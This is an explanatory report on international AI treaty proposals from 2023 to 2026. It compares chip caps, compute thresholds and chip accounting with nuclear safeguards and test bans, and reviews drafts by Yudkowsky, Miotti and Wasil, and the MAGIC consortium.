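# How AI treaty proposals combine limits on chips with limits on their use, 2023 to 2026

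## Chips, computation and the kinds of limit a treaty can set

Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups and AI companies have published proposals for international agreements that would ban, license, slow or deter the development of very capable AI. Many authors fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, and want governments to prevent it until developers can build it safely. Others worry more about a race between the United States and China. Advanced AI runs on specialised chips, and the proposals would limit or count those chips, restrict what their owners may do with them, or, most often, do both.

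Treaty writers favor limits on hardware because governments can control it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons: officials can detect large amounts of hardware, withhold it from particular users, and measure its capacity fairly objectively, and a few firms dominate its supply. Algorithms, data and trained models are much harder to control because anyone who has a copy can make another.

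### AI chips and the firms that make them

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models, normally installed in a data center with thousands of others. A modern AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called parameters, and nearly all the work of training or running it is multiplication and addition on large blocks of numbers. An AI chip does many of these operations at once. The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip from the American designer Nvidia that performs about a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second.

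Nvidia designs such chips but does not manufacture them. The research group Epoch AI describes three critical components in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC of Taiwan fabricates the logic, which does the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies it with data. TSMC then joins the two in a process called advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. It concludes that governments could monitor new production, or halt it altogether, because only a handful of plants matter.

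Of those plants, the ones that do advanced packaging or make high-bandwidth memory would be easier to monitor than the ones that make logic wafers, because AI chips account for most of the demand for both. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American chip designers took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, since phones and PCs use the same wafers. They took 80 to 85% of advanced packaging, even after TSMC expanded its capacity, and nearly all high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025.

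Controls on production do not restrict chips that firms have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the world's stock at 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

### Training, inference and the size of a training run

Training creates or changes a model. The chips process enormous amounts of text or other data and adjust the model's parameters slightly after each batch. Inference runs a finished model, for example to answer a user's question, without changing its parameters. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but users ask for billions of answers, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already took up most of the world's AI computing. The balance varies by company. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 computing roughly evenly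 between inference and research and development, and by the end of that year it was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

The same chip can be used for both training and inference. The sites differ somewhat, because training needs thousands of chips with fast links between them, while operators can spread inference over smaller data centers. But a site built for training can also run inference for customers, and observers cannot tell from its outward appearance which it is doing.

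FLOP measures the size of a training run in floating-point arithmetic operations, and FLOP/s measures the speed of hardware in operations per second. H100-equivalents express an AI chip's speed as a multiple of the speed of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

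Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for results from one another. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives a range of 20 to 60% for language models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide gives 30 to 50% for large training runs. So 40% is a fair guess when the developer has not published a figure.

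Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, and the run performs

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is close to that case. Erben and colleagues estimate that its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also above the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risk. The model is no longer near the top of the range. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first to exceed 10^26 FLOP, and it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

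NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits), but that figure assumes a shortcut in which half the parameters are zero. Without the shortcut, the speed is about 989 trillion FLOP/s, rounded to 10^15 in the example. The chip reaches 1,979 trillion without the shortcut at 8-bit precision, which some developers now use for training. The same chips can therefore do twice as many operations in the same time at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so a treaty has to specify how to count operations.

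A second way to estimate the size of a training run needs no information about chips. It multiplies the model's active parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, then by six. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators, mainly because developers guard the details of their models more closely than the details of their hardware. A treaty inspector who uses the hardware method has to start by counting chips, even if the treaty does not limit their number.

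A limit on training FLOP restricts the computation used to build a model, but the danger depends on what the model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10^24 two years later. Developers also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, and the training total does not include that computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records disagreement among specialists about whether a legal threshold should count only the first long phase of training or also later refinement and inference.

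### Seven kinds of limit

Treaty writers can put limits on the chips, on the work that the chips do, or on the people who design AI.

- A cap on total stock is a ceiling on the chips a state may hold, for example one million H100-equivalents each. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this for the tonnage of warships.
- A cluster limit applies to one site or one connected group of chips and leaves the total free. Scher and colleagues would allow no group larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.
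- A control on production or transfer governs who may make or receive chips. The "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would stop members from exporting large quantities of the best chips to states that do not comply with international safeguards.
- Chip accounting records where chips are and who holds them, with or without a ceiling on their number. Scher and colleagues would have each state update a register of its larger clusters at least every 90 days.
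- A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a treaty bans, licenses or monitors a training run. In the same draft the ban begins at 10^24.
- A restriction on research forbids certain work on methods. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence, even when it needs little hardware.
- A restriction on deployment limits the running of finished models. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, would have an international agency oversee the running of AI as well as its training, with legal limits on computation.

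A "chip cap" is any limit on how many chips may exist, how many chips firms may make, or how many a state or site may hold, so it includes cluster limits. A "use limit" is a rule on what people may use chips for, such as a compute threshold or a restriction on deployment. Research bans don't fit neatly into either category, because a researcher can have a dangerous idea without using an AI chip.

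Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and studies of verification. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include a cap on chip production. Their list of policies does not include a ceiling on a state's total stock of chips. Four of the eight set a compute threshold for an outright ban, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

### How limits on chips and limits on use depend on each other

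The training formula connects the two families. A limit on chips fixes the number of chips, and a compute threshold fixes the total FLOP. Once peak speed and utilisation are known, what remains is time. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, a single run would take this long:

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
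| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

A chip cap limits how much training a state can do in a given time, whatever the state intends. It also lengthens breakout time, the time a state that abandoned an agreement would need to build what the agreement had forbidden. The cap has to be set in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, because a cap on the number of chips would allow more computation whenever a manufacturer released a faster chip.

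A cap on chips, without limits on their use, would have to be very low to prevent large training runs. Keeping a state below 10^25 FLOP in a year, at 40% utilisation, would require a cap of about 800 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 2,000 times that much computing at the end of 2025, and about half of its computing that year went to inference. A cap of 800 would end nearly all of that inference, because it would count chips used for inference the same as chips used to train a forbidden model. A cap high enough to allow that inference would give little protection, because 1.7 million H100-equivalents could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours if their owner could connect them for one run.

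A use limit avoids this in principle, because a compute threshold forbids only large training runs and leaves inference alone. But inspectors have to establish what the chips have been used for, and the table shows how little hardware a violator would need. A thousand unmonitored H100-equivalents would pass 10^24 FLOP in a month. Even honest records from every declared data center in a country would not rule this out. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore require monitoring of every combination of chips large enough to break the threshold. An early scheme in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) would have inspectors check only a sample of chips for traces of a forbidden run, but the sample would still have to come from a reasonably complete list.

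This is why drafts tend to pair the two kinds of rule. Scher and colleagues set their cluster limit partly by calculating how long a small cluster would take to reach their training thresholds. Sixteen H100s, at 8-bit precision and an optimistic 50% utilisation, need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins in their draft, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. A small undeclared cluster could therefore enter the monitored range, but it would take a very long time to reach the banned one. But if better algorithms force the FLOP threshold down by a factor of three each year, the number of chips that can safely go unmonitored falls at the same rate, and small clusters are the hardest to find.

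### What to ask of each proposal

Koopmanschap and Barten divide an agreement into its rules, the institution that enforces them, and the technical means of checking compliance. Proposals differ mainly on four questions.

Officials may count chips, H100-equivalents, FLOP or some mixture, and it matters whether the total includes older chips and gaming hardware. What an agreement forbids also depends on where it sets the limit. Bans on training above 10^24 FLOP and above 10^27 FLOP both use compute thresholds, but the lower one would have prohibited training many of the models already in public use when Scher and colleagues wrote.

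Aguirre gives the task of checking compliance to a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues also want American and Chinese inspectors to approve medium-sized training runs in person. After a breach, Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and would allow states to go as far as disrupting the offending project. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and do not specify a response.

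## Two nuclear models: counting material and banning tests

Nuclear agreements are the usual precedent for AI treaty proposals. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that nuclear models dominate among proposals that address catastrophic risk. The proposals borrow from two kinds of agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its members hold uranium and plutonium for civilian purposes, and inspectors track the material to make sure that nobody turns it into weapons. The test bans forbid nuclear explosions, which sensors can detect from far away, but do not restrict the material.

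### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom), all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects all their civilian nuclear material. They keep the right to nuclear power, and the treaty does not cap how much uranium or plutonium they may hold. In the terms used for AI, it combines a limit on use with accounting of material.

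Inspectors follow the material because it is the hardest part of a bomb to get. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that designing and assembling the weapon is comparatively simple, and that centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons.

A government starts by declaring every facility that holds nuclear material, except mines, ore mills and some waste sites. It also submits each facility's design, and inspectors compare the floor plan with the building. Baker points out that even a false declaration helps inspectors, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one.

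The operator of each facility divides it into material balance areas, zones where staff can measure whatever enters and leaves. At intervals, typically once a year, the operator measures everything present and compares the result with the books. The *Safeguards Glossary* of the IAEA (2022) gives the equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the inventory according to the records.

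Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 880 kg. Its books show 320 kg, but the operator measures only 317 kg:

MUF = (300 + 900 − 880) − 317 = 3 kg.

A shortfall of 3 kg does not necessarily mean theft, because nobody can measure powders and liquids exactly. The IAEA expects plants of this kind to calculate their material balance with a standard deviation of 0.5%, which is 4.5 kg on the 900 kg received. The shortfall is also smaller than a "significant quantity", the IAEA's term for roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Baker reports that some critics think a bomb could take between a half and an eighth as much.

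Large plants are harder to check. At plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the material balance has a standard deviation of about 1% of the plutonium handled. For a plant that handles 800 kg between inventories, that is about 8 kg, or one significant quantity. Material in countable pieces, such as complete fuel assemblies, doesn't have this measurement error, so the IAEA expects the balance to be exactly zero and investigates if it isn't.

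Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again. When a container goes into storage, inspectors can close it with a seal that shows tampering or point a camera at it. If the seal is intact, or the footage shows that nobody touched the container, the previous measurement still holds.

The IAEA bases the time between inspections on how quickly a state could turn the nuclear material into weapon parts. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and also at random times. They take quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect a large theft from a few of them, and precise measurements of a random sample to detect small thefts from many. For the most sensitive material, they aim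 for a 90 to 95% chance of detection. If a government cannot explain a serious discrepancy, the IAEA can report it to the UN Security Council, and the member states decide how to respond.

All this is fairly cheap. Baker puts the IAEA's verification budget for 2022 at about $150 million.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Baker found no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these safeguards. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities that the standard inspections missed. Iraq came closest to a bomb. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that it had run a weapons program in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting.

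The inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but had little power to check whether it was complete. Experts cited by Baker say this was because negotiators in the early 1970s assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret plant, that most states could not build a whole fuel cycle alone, and that governments would not let inspectors roam.

In response, the IAEA began to use powers it had neglected, including environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and test the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium. In 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a template for a further agreement with each state. A state that signs such an agreement has to report on its uranium mines, on research into the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, and on factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24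 hours' notice and, with some qualifications, take environmental samples anywhere in the country.

The protocol is optional, and many states have not adopted one. The IAEA also depends heavily on intelligence agencies to find secret facilities. It has investigated such facilities in four states, and in three of them it learned where to look mainly from these agencies. The exception was Iraq, where it had special powers from the Security Council. Checking for secret work also takes time. At the end of 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared material or activities.

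The five nuclear-weapon states have accepted much narrower safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions about these states cover only "selected facilities", and that the states may withdraw material from them. So the United States and China, the two countries whose chips matter most to an AI treaty, have never let the IAEA account for all their nuclear material.

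### From a 150-kiloton limit to a complete ban

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. In the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, each side promises to carry out no underground weapon test above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976, and to keep the number of tests to a minimum. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts that limit at about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and a hundredth that of the largest American test. The treaty is the closest nuclear precedent for a compute threshold because it forbids tests only above a certain size.

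The treaty covered weapon tests, but engineers also hoped to use nuclear explosions for mining and digging canals. A state could have tested a large weapon and called it excavation. The two governments therefore negotiated a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. An American statement of the time, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, calls the first treaty incomplete without the second. A compute threshold that exempted civilian training would leave a similar but much larger loophole, because companies carry out most large training runs for commercial reasons.

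Neither side ratified the threshold treaty for many years, but according to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, both announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit. Ronald Reagan later accused the Soviets of violating it, and the two sides eventually resolved the dispute. The treaty entered into force in December 1990. The Arms Control Association lists its verification methods as seismic monitoring, shock-wave measurements at the test site, and on-site inspection.

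The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, has no threshold and no exemption for peaceful explosions. Its first article bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", as printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs a network of about 300 stations. Seismic stations detect waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and radionuclide stations detect radioactive particles. Analysts locate an explosion by comparing when its waves reached different stations, and they trace particles to their source by running a model of the winds backwards. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Baker estimates that verification cost about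 $100 million in 2020.

Thirty years on, the treaty is still not in force. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on a fixed list have ratified it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2026). According to a 2025 conference declaration published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 35 have ratified and nine have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, according to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The ninth is Russia, which revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. The US Senate had rejected the treaty 51 to 48 in 1999. The CTBTO (2026) still calls bringing the treaty into force a central priority.

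The treaty's failure to take effect has done limited damage. States can host the sensors on their own territory without it, and they do. Baker judged in 2023 that the signatories had kept to the ban. But the CTBTO cannot inspect a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect, and even then at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each inspection.

### Chips as material, training runs as tests

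Proposals that adapt these agreements to AI treat chips like uranium and plutonium, and large training runs like nuclear tests. Those for an "IAEA for AI" and an "NPT for AI" start from the comparison between chips and nuclear material. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* bases its chip agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule against exporting nuclear material to states outside safeguards.

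Chips are well suited to this kind of accounting. They can be counted individually, so the number on record should match the number found exactly, and a manufacturer can give each chip an identifier that is hard to forge. Baker notes that the chip supply chain is also more concentrated than uranium's.

A data center that starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 12,000 and ships out 7,000 should have 105,000 at the end. If only 104,000 are there, 1,000 are missing, and measurement error cannot explain the difference. Inspectors could detect this without counting every chip by picking identifiers at random from the declared list and asking to see those chips. Baker takes this method from Shavit's 2023 scheme for monitoring training. If 1,000 are missing, about 240 checks would give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

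Inspectors need more checks if a much smaller number of missing chips is dangerous. A treaty would need its own significant quantity, which could be set at the number of chips able to complete a forbidden training run in a year. For a ban at 10^24 FLOP, that is about 80 H100s at 40% utilisation. Detecting 80 missing chips among 105,000 with the same 90% chance takes about 3,000 checks. If better algorithms force the threshold down by a factor of three each year, as the estimate cited by Scher and colleagues implies, the significant quantity falls to about nine chips after two years, and inspectors need nearly 24,000 checks. The IAEA has not had this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall so quickly.

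Baker's appendix describes how a complete system might work, but stresses that this is an illustration, not a recommendation. States would report the location and identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip and of the machines that make such chips. Instruments in the factories would record production, and monitors at the gates would look for unreported shipments. Satellites, purchase records and short-notice inspections would help find secret data centers. Most of these methods have a close nuclear counterpart.

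Baker expects three main obstacles: fear of espionage, cost, and the lack of legal precedent. Baker argues that preparation could reduce each one to a difficulty that some nuclear agreement has overcome. Governments have let inspectors work close to secret centrifuge designs. In American and Russian missile inspections, a soft cover over the warheads let inspectors count them without seeing their shape. Baker calculates that inspecting data centers would cost less than nuclear safeguards or very roughly the same. This assumes that the rules cover only AI development that takes a great deal of computing, and that developers can't use consumer chips to get around them.

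This is good evidence that states could agree to count chips, but much weaker evidence that they could verify how the chips have been used. Baker lists as one difference that nuclear verification offers no obvious model for checking the use of hardware or software. The optimism depends on methods that were still research topics in 2023, such as a log on the chip that shows tampering.

### Where the comparison fails

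Scale and speed are more serious obstacles to applying the IAEA model to AI than dual use is. Hatz reports that critics often object that AI is a general-purpose technology and nuclear weapons are not, but the IAEA already deals with material that is mostly in civilian use. Businesses own millions of AI chips, and they install, replace and resell them all the time. Inspections would also have to be far more frequent. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs only about seven hours to reach 10^24 FLOP, so monthly inspections would come long after the run had finished.

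*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that nuclear material gives off radiation that guards can detect at a border, while chips do not. Environmental sampling also has no obvious counterpart for AI. It made the Additional Protocol useful in Iran, where inspectors found traces of processed uranium at three suspected sites. A satellite might reveal a secret data center, but not what its chips were doing. The test-ban network can monitor a country that refuses all cooperation, but a training run has no seismic signal. A ban on training runs would therefore need access to the data center or reliable records from it.

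This also affects what an unratified treaty could achieve. Washington and Moscow observed the 150-kiloton limit for 14 years before it had legal force, using seismic monitoring as a rough check on each other. The comprehensive ban survives in a similar way. An unratified training ban would have no such check, because the only good evidence would come from inspections that governments had not yet agreed to. A clause that let any one of 44 states block entry into force would therefore weaken an AI treaty more than it has weakened the test ban.

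The material balance equation works because plutonium is conserved, so a kilogram that leaves one plant has to be somewhere else. A trained model is a file, and copying it leaves the original in place, so no loss appears in the accounts. Accounting can therefore cover chips but not models. A ban has to stop the training run before it happens, because a stolen or published copy of the trained model could run on any suitable hardware in the world.

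In one respect, though, the ban on training is stronger than a ban on nuclear tests, because a model can't exist without a training run. A state under a test ban could still build a bomb and keep it untested.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects more generally that an "IAEA for AI" might copy the agency's form without the measurements that make it credible. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capabilities have no equivalent. This objection is strong against an agency that certified models as safe, but weaker against one that counted chips. Chips are as easy to count as centrifuges, although a chip count, like a compute threshold, measures capability only indirectly.

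The politics were different too. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. The Baruch Plan, an earlier American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China could object to a chip agreement that froze an American lead for the same reason.

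Hatz replies to the critics that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not help a treaty writer who wants to copy a particular mechanism, which still has to work on chips.

### Why proposals combine the two

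Enforcing a ban on training runs requires a list of the buildings with enough chips for a forbidden run, whereas a nuclear test ban needs no list of laboratories because an explosion reveals its location. Chip accounting would provide that list, but it would not restrict training on its own. A government could truthfully declare every chip, account for all of them every year, and still train any model it liked. A rule modeled on the test ban would add an agreed prohibition on certain training runs.

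The Non-Proliferation Treaty already combines material accounting with a ban on an act, making a bomb. But a state that wants a bomb has to take plutonium from a civilian plant, in which case the plant's material balance will show a loss, or make it in secret. A developer can train a forbidden model on declared chips in a declared building without any chip going missing. An AI agreement therefore also needs chip-use verification, which means checking what known chips have been used for. The IAEA's rules illustrate why this may be hard to negotiate. They let a state ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors can measure what enters and leaves without seeing the process. An AI company would want the same protection for its server rooms, but counting the chips that enter and leave would not show inspectors what the chips had computed.

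Baker suggests starting with a limited system that has flexible powers, so that governments can strengthen it quickly when the political will appears. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards began with research reactors, spread to all declared facilities, and covered undeclared ones only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. Changes that each state had to ratify took years longer than those decided by majority vote. An AI register could likewise start with the largest data centers, before governments agree on which training runs to ban. But the nuclear system took decades to build, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that AI progress is unlikely to leave that much time.

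## 2023: the first proposals to ban large training runs

In a TIME article published on 29 March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had warned about superintelligent AI for two decades. He expected that a superhuman AI built with anything like the methods of the time would kill everyone, and he guessed that learning to build one safely could take 30 years or more. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign it because he thought it asked for too little.

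The ban would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Yudkowsky gave no number, but he wanted governments to lower the cap over the years as better algorithms made training more efficient. For hardware, he proposed that governments close all large clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI) and track every GPU sold. He considered only one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology, without text from the internet, and he would drop it if it complicated matters.

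Most of the criticism concerned enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

Critics accused him of calling for violence, and some claimed that he had proposed nuclear strikes. He answered both charges within two days. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and that he had been frank about the use of force so that opponents could argue that the policy was not worth its consequences. He said he meant conventional strikes, which risked nuclear retaliation by the target. He wanted the members to announce the threat in advance because he thought unclear threats had led to both world wars.

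He conceded that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and called it extraordinary to threaten states that don't. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. He thought the strike might have kept Iraq from having a bomb when it invaded Kuwait. The precedent is mixed, because Iraq still ran a secret weapons program, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War.

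Whether the threat is reasonable depends largely on how likely the disaster is. Yudkowsky considered extinction the obvious result of building superhuman AI. Someone who put the chance at 10% could support a treaty and still think a nuclear war over a data center was the greater danger. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the plan. The plan had no legal text until 2025, when *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanied his book with Nate Soares.

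### The Miotti and Wasil treaty

Seven months after the article, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a template for governments with 14 articles. They borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, was then at the AI company Conjecture, and Wasil was an independent researcher.

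Article II would require each state to ban the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a "moratorium threshold", which starts at 10^24 FLOP of training. The ban would apply to both civilians and the military. A lower "danger threshold" starts at 10^21 FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system between the two would have to show that they follow safeguards, such as outside audits and risk assessments.

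The article forbids possessing and using models as well as training them, and it makes no exception for existing models, so it would have outlawed some that companies already had. One was Google's PaLM, from 2022, which took about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. The danger threshold of 10^21 operations is also low enough that the regulations could apply to a university project, since a single H100 at 40% utilisation performs that many in about a month.

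The unit is also a problem, because Article I counts FLOP at 32-bit precision, which developers rarely use for large models, and the draft has no rule for converting 16-bit or 8-bit operations.

Article II also forbids human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they take. This covers dangerous AI that a very efficient method could produce below 10^24 FLOP. But the draft defines human-level AI only as human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and it includes no test for whether a model qualifies.

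Under Article III, the member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold. Under Article VI, an international agency would adjust both thresholds once the members had created it. Miotti and Wasil expected the numbers to fall as algorithms improved. The agency could also lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely.

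The annual review is meant to answer the objection that a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. It does so only partly, because the states promise to review the number but not to lower it. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of three each year, so a single year of deadlock in Geneva would leave it three times too high. A threshold of 10^24 in late 2023 should have come down to about 3.7 × 10^22 by late 2026, an amount of computation that 36 H100s could perform in a month.

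Article IV requires emergency plans. Each state would have to show in regular tests that it could stop a training run before or immediately after the run crossed the threshold, and that it could withdraw online access to a dangerous model.

Article V gives little detail on verification. States would report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, a term the draft does not define. The reporting procedure must let the authorities verify the hardware in declared facilities and detect secret ones. But a government that hides a data center will leave it out of its report, so detection would need another method, which the draft does not provide. The states also recognise that inspections need a protocol for independent evaluators, and they promise to negotiate in good faith over both the protocol and the agency.

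The ban could take effect before anyone had agreed how to verify compliance. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. Requiring only two ratifications avoids the veto that has kept the comprehensive nuclear test ban out of force for 30 years, but two states could ratify long before the inspectors existed. Until inspectors were in place, members would rely on their own intelligence and on whistleblowers, whom Article VIII protects.

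Article VII covers benefit-sharing in one sentence, which would commit the states to work together in good faith so that the benefits of safe AI reach the whole world. It does not mention money, technology or access to computing. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members that gave up nuclear weapons kept a right to nuclear power. Here, a country without large AI companies would give up the chance to build them in exchange for a much less definite benefit.

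### One laboratory above the cap

Miotti (2023) set out the wider plan in *Taking control*, a set of recommendations for the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. He argued that voluntary commitments by AI companies would not be enough, because a company could decide for itself what risk to run and could drop its commitments if a competitor seemed more dangerous. The plan combines the cap of 10^24 FLOP with safety rules for runs below it and one international laboratory that may exceed it.

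Miotti's reasons for choosing 10^24 are rather general. He cites a 1998 extrapolation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which implied that computers would match the human brain in the 2020s. He also cites GPT-4's high scores on professional exams and AI companies' forecasts that human-level AI could arrive within a few years. These points support having a cap soon, but they don't favor 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. His one practical reason is that the great majority of AI development needs far less than 10^24. Miotti warns that a threshold set too low would let someone build human-level AI outside the laboratory, but this is backwards, because a lower threshold forbids more training runs.

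A version of the paper dated 30 September 2025 lists Miotti as the sole author and still recommends a limit of 10^24 FLOP. By then xAI's Grok-3 had passed 10^26 FLOP, so a limit that would have held companies near their existing level in 2023 would have required them to go back to much smaller training runs.

For runs below the cap but above the danger threshold, developers would have to provide positive evidence of safety. Miotti compares this with nuclear power, where the operator must show that a reactor keeps the added cancer risk below a set level. He admits that AI experts do not yet know how to provide such evidence. Regulators who applied the rule strictly would therefore have to refuse every application, and the ban would in practice begin at the danger threshold.

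In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Everywhere else, governments would order cloud companies, which rent computing to most AI developers, to block training runs above a computing cap. They expected this to need no new monitoring within each country, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs.

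That would work better against a start-up than against the largest developers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon run the biggest clouds and also train their own models, so they would be policing themselves. A government that wanted to cheat could tell its cloud companies to ignore violations. Hausenloy and colleagues make the member states responsible for verifying one another's enforcement, but they leave the detailed rules to others and do not discuss whether governments would agree to the plan.

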